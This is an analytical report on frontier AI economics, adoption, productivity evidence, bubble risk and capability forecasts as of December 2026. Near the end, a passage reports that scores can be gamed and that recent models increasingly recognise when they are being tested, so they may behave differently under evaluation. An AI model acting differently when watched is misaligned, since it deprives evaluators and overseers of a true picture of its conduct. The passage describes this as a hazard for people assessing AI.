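Two trials of Copilot measured how much workers used it. In a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 companies, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues found that about 80% of those given Copilot used it, and that these users spent two hours less on email each week. During a three-month trial at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, about two-thirds of the 1,000 licence holders used it at least weekly and 30% used it daily. These rates are far higher than 3D television ever achieved, though both trials took place when the tool was new.

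*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers the chat version of Copilot from June to September 2025. Requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of the total, while the share for drafting and polishing documents rose. The study treats this as a sign that Copilot is becoming more embedded in daily work. That may be right, but these are shares of all requests, so they could look the same if half the licence holders had stopped using it.

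### What businesses buy

Evidence on business customers improved in October 2026, when Anthropic filed its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The two add up to about $131 billion, but the sum mixes accounting methods. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking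 to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which counts everything a customer pays, while some competitors exclude their partners' share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the marketplaces kept a fifth of those sales, Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $73 billion on the other method.

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from charges that depend on how much text its models process. A customer who stops using the models stops paying these charges, so this revenue measures use as well as sales. The filing also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a set of customers was spending about nine times as much as the same customers had spent a year earlier. This figure doesn't show how many customers left, because it would be the same if half had left and the rest were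 spending 18 times as much.

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year supplied 74% of it, and the five largest supplied about a quarter. Large customers can leave, and Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

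### Prices, costs and losses

General Motors leased its electric car for far less than the car cost to supply, so the leases were weak evidence of demand. It is fair to ask whether AI companies are also pricing far below cost.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, 58% of its revenue. That covers research as well as serving customers, so customers as a whole paid more than the computing used to serve them cost. Some customers, such as heavy users on fixed subscriptions, may still cost more to serve than they pay.

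Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue. Its headline loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year came mostly from an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, it recorded the notes' rising value as an expense.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*), and its latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion. A quarter of its $50 billion annualised revenue is $12.5 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. Landymore reports that its November revenue figure was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's hopes, because customers had not increased their spending.

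Companies have little room to raise prices in the consumer market. Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10% price rise would reduce paying users by 46%, and nearly all subscribers are on plans of $30 a month or less. Some of the lost subscribers would switch to a competitor. This limit on prices benefits users at the expense of the companies' profits, and it would not stop people using AI.

### Trials of productivity

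Customers will keep paying for a product only if it helps them. The best-known test of whether AI helps initially found that it slowed people down. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

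In February 2026, METR published a larger follow-up with newer models. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR called this type of trial unreliable and began changing its design. The refusals also suggest that some developers valued AI enough to turn down paid work rather than do without it, which few owners of 3D televisions would have done to keep using theirs.

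Trials in companies found gains earlier. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three randomised experiments, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that access to a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and completed tasks are not always useful. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a research review from the International Center for Law & Economics, also found large gains on individual tasks and within companies.

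The gains are much harder to find across whole economies. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for an NBER paper published in February 2026. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Another study from that month, by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, compared more than 12,000 European companies and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%. Its definition of AI included older kinds of data analysis, so chatbots may account for only part of that gain.

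These results are consistent with each other if a small number of heavy users get most of the benefit. They also describe AI as it was in 2025, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since the first quarter of 2026. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor before it raised their output, and believers in AI argue that it could follow the same path. But that argument could explain away any disappointing result, so it is not evidence that the gains are coming.

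### Spending, debt and the fall in chip shares

Investors have committed far more money to AI than customers have. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend about $765 billion on AI-related buildings and equipment in 2026 and about $1.6 trillion in 2031 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about a sixth of the 2026 figure. The comparison is a little unfair because the equipment will last several years and other businesses use it too.

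Much of the money is borrowed. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures despite recent falls. In one example of circular financing, Google owns part of Anthropic, which has committed at least $121 billion to Google for computing, so some of Google's investment can return to it as revenue.

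Chip shares fell during the autumn. Taiwan's main share index, in which the chipmaker TSMC has by far the largest weight, fell by 3,738 points, its biggest points drop ever, because investors were unsure how the United States would treat AI data centres after its midterm elections (The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026)). The record exaggerates the fall, since the same percentage drop equals more points when the index is high.

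The main evidence that the industry is not overbuilt comes from Warren and Gildea, who estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They argue that past busts came when companies built ahead of paying customers, which AI companies have not yet done. But to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year. Two years at that rate would multiply revenue by 2.7, which implies that yearly costs will be about 3.8 times today's. If revenue grew by 40% a year, it would cover only about 73% of those costs, though companies could still cancel undelivered chip orders.

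The 143% also depends on whether money from AI developers' investors is counted. If infrastructure revenue includes the rent that developers pay for computers, some of that revenue comes from their investors, and given OpenAI's losses, the amount could be large.

Anthropic has agreed to purchases and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of the cost to fall before the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter rate of spending on computing. To keep revenue at 1.72 times computing costs, as in the third quarter, it would need to average about $183 billion a year in revenue, a little over twice its October rate. That looks within reach for a company that has grown ninefold in ten months, but the payments are due even if the growth stops.

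### The four conditions for a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble are uncertainty about who will profit, pure-play companies, a simple story and novice investors. Goldfarb gave AI a bubble score of eight out of eight in a 2025 Wired article by Brian Merchant.

Three of the conditions look at least as strong now. The leading developers were still private companies in 2025, but in November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record, and its shares rose on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The BBC called Anthropic the first purely AI-focused company to offer its shares to the public, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account, including novices, can now buy the shares. The story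 is also compelling. Anthropic's filing referred to a coming "age of miracles", and the day after trading began its mathematician released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lindbergh's flight helped aviation shares in a similar way.

It is now clear that chipmakers earn a great deal from AI. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, had $75.2 billion in data-centre revenue in a single quarter. It is much less clear whether AI developers can also earn large profits, because their subscribers switch providers so readily.

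In May, before Anthropic published its accounts, Wang and Chen argued against a single verdict on the whole industry. They judged that the large infrastructure companies had solid earnings behind their share prices, while some private developers, thin-margin application companies and speculative data-centre projects showed signs of a bubble. This distinction is still more useful than a single verdict, because a bondholder in a half-built data centre and a shareholder in Nvidia face different risks.

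Other researchers look for the disappointment that Gartner's hype cycle predicts. A study described in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* found that venture investment, web traffic and interest in generative AI had mostly kept growing, although traffic dipped in mid-2023. Of these, investment and interest are measures of attention, while traffic is not.

### Whether investors lose and whether AI lasts

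Amazon's record shows that whether a technology succeeds is a separate question from whether investing in it is profitable. Lisa notes that repeat customers accounted for 76% of Amazon's orders in the first quarter of 2000. Its shares then lost more than 90% of their value, but the business kept growing. An investor who bought at the peak was right about the technology but waited years to recover the money.

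Many AI investors are quite likely to lose money. Most booms that needed a physical buildout ended badly, and this one relies on debt and on growth of 64% a year. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic is worth about 18 times its annualised revenue. That is far lower than the multiple for eToys, which investors valued at more than 250 times its sales, but it still depends on several more years of rapid growth.

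A bust would do less damage to the technology. The trained models would still exist, and Anthropic's customers already pay more than it costs to run its models. Companies can also download open-weight models and run them themselves, so they would keep those models if the developer went bankrupt, unlike viewers who lost a 3D channel when it closed.

Progress would suffer more, because larger budgets have accounted for more than half of the growth in training computation, and lenders who had just lost money would not keep funding them. Some of the revenue would disappear too, because AI start-ups pay for models with their investors' money. Frontier AI could then stall, as nuclear power did.

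### The market readings for December 2026

| Indicator | Consumers | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat use | Favourable | Favourable |
| Paid niche | Missing | Favourable |
| Attention | Favourable | Favourable |

Repeat use among businesses gets a favourable reading based on customers who pay by usage, but the reading would be missing for assistants bundled into office software. The reading for a paid niche among consumers is missing because nobody has published what it costs to serve a subscriber, so it is unclear whether $20 a month covers that cost. Software developers are the clearest case of a paid niche, since they buy more as the models improve and some now refuse to work without them.

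## How far the indicators can be trusted on frontier AI claims

The indicators are more favourable for frontier AI at its checkpoint than they were for any of the seven historical technologies, at least for checkable work and business customers. But they support some claims about AI much better than others.

### Three kinds of claim

A present claim describes what AI systems can do now. A trend claim is a prediction that a measured improvement will continue for a stated time. A threshold claim is a prediction that AI will reach a new level, such as automating AI research or transforming the economy, by some date.

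| Claim | Example | Indicators that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Models complete half of checkable software tasks that take a person 27 hours | Parity gap, reach, paid niche, repeat use |
| Trend | Time horizons will grow at their recent rate until the end of 2030 | Steady improvement, limiting input |
| Threshold | AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027 | Parity gap, if anyone knows where the threshold is |

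Claims about what frontier AI can do now are the easiest to check, because other people can repeat the test. The usual mistake is to extend these claims to work that nobody measured.

A threshold claim needs both a trend and an estimate of where the threshold lies, and that estimate is often a guess. The AI Futures Project, best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had already cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead,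 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If time horizons double every four months, as he assumed, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Moravec had the same difficulty in 1998, when he had a good price curve for computers but could only guess how much computation a brain needs.

The seven historical cases are evidence about survival and wide use, because those outcomes define a success, a stall or a dead end. They are much weaker evidence about dates. The solar trend of 1980 pointed to competitive prices in 15 years, but reaching them took 37. The cases also provide almost no evidence about how powerful a technology will eventually become. Someone applying the indicators in 1998 could have inferred from the favourable readings that banks would go on buying neural networks to read cheques, but not that the descendants of those networks would help prove the Riemann hypothesis.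 In addition, none of the seven technologies took over its own development.

### A trend claim four years ahead

The leading 50% time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 27 hours in November 2026, a 3,240-fold increase, or about 7.5-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring it to about 87,000 hours, or about 44 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error, (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m), gives a rough idea of how far to trust a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes. The horizon record has four yearly changes (eightfold, tenfold, ninefold and 4.5-fold), and a thirty-year cost record has thirty. Four years ahead, this gives

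- time horizons: 3/1 × (4 + 16/4) = 24
- thirty-year cost record: 29/27 × (4 + 16/30) ≈ 4.9

The typical error is the square root, so the short record would more than double the error even if both series were equally erratic. Time horizons are also more erratic, with yearly changes that have a standard deviation of 0.36 in logarithms, compared with 0.15 for solar modules, the example used here of a long cost record.

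| | Time horizon | Solar module price |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly changes in the record | 4 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of yearly changes | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Central forecast after four years | 44 working years | 33% cheaper |
| 95% band, as a factor either way | 25 | 1.9 |
| 95% band | 1.8 to 1,080 working years | 65% cheaper to 29% dearer |

The band for time horizons is so wide that the central figure is nearly useless, but even its lower edge is a 130-fold increase. The solar band, by contrast, includes modules getting more expensive. Time horizons have grown so quickly, compared with their year-to-year variation, that on this model they are almost certain to be much longer in 2030. But the model assumes that the average rate of improvement will last, which sceptics doubt, and steady trends can end, as the rise in aircraft speeds did after 1959.

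The estimate of 0.36 is itself uncertain. Leaving out the 2026 figure lowers it to 0.11, which makes time horizons look steadier than solar prices. But that leaves only three yearly changes, and three similar numbers are too few to show how erratic a series is. The formula also gives no finite answer for three changes, because m − 3 is then zero.

Technologies that improve faster tend to improve more erratically. The two curves that Farmer and Lafond fitted to this pattern imply a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.6 for anything improving as fast as time horizons, which would widen the band further. That is a long extrapolation, since the fastest-improving technology in their sample, DNA sequencing, improved less than half as fast.

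### Why the formula fits AI badly

Solar module prices are largely comparable from year to year, but METR has changed its tests as models became too capable for them, so the 4.5-fold increase in 2026 may not reflect a real slowdown.

Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold rise between GPT-4 and o1 (from 4 minutes to 40) was in the range where difficulty barely increased. This suggests that progress was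 less even than the smooth rise in horizons implies, and that the ninefold rise after o1 was the bigger achievement.

Time horizons become less meaningful when they are very long. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra points out that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Most big software projects look more like sets of shorter tasks that a team can divide up, so an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. If so, the gap between a horizon of 2 working years and one of 44 might matter less than its size would imply.

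Random-walk forecasts also don't account for limits on budgets, though larger budgets have supplied more than half of the growth in training computation. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that, at the pace seen so far, the last stage of the AI 2027 scenario, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, they moved that stage to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

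Finally, developers train models on tasks that resemble the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But Epoch AI warned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. METR measures time horizons on checkable tasks, so the trend could continue while models improve more slowly at the work users care about.

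### How recent forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only company leaders overestimated it. The table adds two forecasts that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded.

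| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
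| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 (the Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid flow) |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion by end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | about $20 billion |

Many of these misses share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so forecasters settled between the old rate and the new one. A slowdown in 2027 could make the same people too optimistic all at once. Todd also had a stake in the result, because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, though he did report a revenue forecast of his own that may prove too high.

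Cotra's forecast shows how quickly such judgements can change. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to more than 100. METR's November figure was 27 hours, but it comes from harder tasks, so comparing it directly with her forecasts is unfair to the revised one. At face value, it makes her January forecast almost exact and her revised forecast nearly four times too high. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

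Other forecasts came too early. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not start even a small paid service until 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August, and only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four it marked as missed were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton), that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk), and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman of OpenAI). Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are likely to be the boldest.

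Some early forecasts were only slightly early. ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* in August 2025 that there had been fairly compelling arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then. The best model at the time reached just over two hours, but another passed eight about six months later. Amodei's 90% forecast was also slightly early, at least inside his own company. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic put the share of its merged code written by Claude at 80% in May 2026. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months tends to arrive in six to eighteen months.

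Forecasts mostly underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, but they overestimated how far it would replace whole occupations or join the workforce. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Whether past technologies are a fair comparison

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), makes the best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, and expect its effects to spread slowly through the economy as people and organisations adapt.

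Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in a section heading of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who joined their side out of disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it. The evidence that matters is what happens after people adopt the tools.

AI has gone furthest in software, and the evidence there favours them. In a note on Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI does, Narayanan argues that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. Human review is one reason. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report of a study in which review absorbed the time that coding agents saved, so companies produced more code without shipping more software. Narayanan expects people to keep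 the work that is hard to specify, and thinks that even fully automating specifiable tasks would not cause a sudden break.

The opposing argument is that no earlier technology could improve itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The best evidence that something like this has begun is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up about twofold (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Using these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI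 researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%.

AI could speed up AI research without causing an explosion in capability. Davidson describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better AI. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much each turn adds. If a 1% gain in capability leads to a further 0.6% after one turn, the gains shrink each time and add up to 2.5%. If it leads to a further 1.1%, the gains keep growing until something else runs short. METR's findings led Davidson to expect full automation of AI research sooner than he had before, but only moderately raised his expectation of an explosion.

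AI that helps build better AI has a partial precedent. Engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades, and chips improved exponentially without an explosion in the rate of progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each further doubling was getting harder. But people did much of the work throughout, and this history cannot settle the disputed question of what happens when they no longer have to.

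Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Lifland on this point than the two sides' slogans suggest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. On 20 November Kapoor, commenting on METR's latest tests, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The stronger evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the wider economy, where adoption has been slow, and Lifland on the pace inside one laboratory, but neither body of evidence refutes the other.

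### Mistakes to guard against

Developers can improve a score without improving the work it is supposed to represent. METR checks for this by flagging suspicious successes, both with software and by hand, and having several people review them. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, so their conduct in a test may be a poor guide to their conduct at work. Researchers writing in METR's notes compared 19 tests of whether models behave well with 36 tests of ability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake. The best protection is to look at outcomes that developers do not train on, such as whether a project's maintainers accept a fix.

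Much of the most important evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and redacted parts of it, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made, and said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio notes that the assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Outsiders cannot rule out bias without seeing the redacted material, though the timing is not evidence of it. OpenAI's figures for delegated research tasks are easier to trust because they are unflattering. Naam wants Anthropic to publish similar data.

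Forecasters can also easily choose an indicator after seeing which way things are going. The December 2026 readings for frontier AI have this weakness, because ChatGPT already had more than a billion weekly users when the checkpoint was set. Similarly, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder after seeing an impressive model, which makes an early date easier to reach. But in August 2026, almost three months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group adopted the speed-up that AI gives software engineers as its preferred measure. METR's result could not have influenced that choice, so the forecast based on that measure deserves more weight.
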